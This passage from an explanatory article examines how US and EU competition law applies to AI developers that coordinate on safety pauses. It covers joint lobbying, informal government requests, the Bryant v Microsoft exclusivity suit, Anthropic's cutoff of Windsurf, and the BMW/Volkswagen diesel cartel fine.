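| Justice Department business review | The department's view of one specific proposal | Partly, for the same reason |
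| A law requiring developers to pause | A legal duty, which removes the need for an agreement | Yes |

Guidelines may be the most realistic of these. The two agencies withdrew their guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal, so his suspicion of an exemption doesn't mean he opposes clearer rules. In February 2026 the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, which ProMarket takes as a sign that the agencies accept the need for some cooperation.

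Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. That is probably right for tests, incident reports and research, but existing law does not clearly protect companies that promise to stop releasing models.

Competitors can also lobby together for a law that would make everyone pause. The Supreme Court has long protected joint appeals to government, even when the competitors making them hope to benefit. This protection would help the defendants in *Buist* to the extent that their statements asked officials to act, but it would not cover any agreement among them to slow down before officials acted.

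An informal request from an official offers less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that government officials had known about and approved of their programme to raise prices. The Supreme Court said this gave them no immunity, because only Congress could grant it. If the NSA asked two developers to pause cryptography research, each could decide separately to comply without agreeing with the other. But if they also promised each other to stay paused, the NSA's request might not protect them.

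### Agreements with suppliers and customers

Competition law usually treats agreements between competitors more strictly than vertical agreements, which are between companies at different stages of production, such as a cloud provider and an AI developer. Vertical agreements can restrict competition, but they can also encourage investment, so courts generally weigh their effects.

Microsoft's former position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider led to a lawsuit in October 2025. The plaintiffs in *Bryant et al v Microsoft Corporation* (2025) allege that the exclusivity agreement restricted the computing power available for ChatGPT, which raised prices and reduced quality for subscribers. They also call Microsoft a "horizontal competitor" of OpenAI. Microsoft sells its own AI assistant, Copilot, so it could have profited from making a rival's product worse.

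Microsoft can reply that it invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and built the computers on which OpenAI trained its models. If Microsoft would not have done this without exclusivity, the agreement may have made ChatGPT better or brought it out sooner. The plaintiffs have a better case for the period after ChatGPT became successful, when OpenAI could probably have found other suppliers. They would still have to show that more computing power would have led to lower prices, and that OpenAI would not have used it to train new models instead.

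A company has even more freedom when it decides alone not to supply a customer. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. Windsurf's users could still connect to Claude with their own Anthropic accounts.

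Section 1 of the Sherman Act doesn't cover Anthropic's decision to stop supplying Windsurf if Anthropic made it alone. Section 2 restricts what monopolists can do, but courts rarely force even a monopolist to deal with a competitor, and Anthropic had several strong rivals. If Anthropic and Google had agreed to stop supplying Windsurf, the case would have been much more serious, because Windsurf would have lost two suppliers through an agreement between competitors.

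### How EU law differs

The EU's main rule on agreements, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, is in some ways broader than section 1 of the US Sherman Act. It covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly cooperate without reaching an agreement, and explicitly mentions limits on technical development. Companies that publicly support a slowdown, then hold private talks and slow their releases, might therefore face more legal risk in the EU than in the US.

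In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the arrangement. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on a limit to technical development.

EU law lets companies defend any agreement that restricts competition. Even a serious restriction is lawful if it improves production or contributes to technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition. Developers could argue that a short pause after a failed test meets these conditions, but they would have to prove all four. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all sell their models in the EU, so an exemption from the US Congress would not protect them there.
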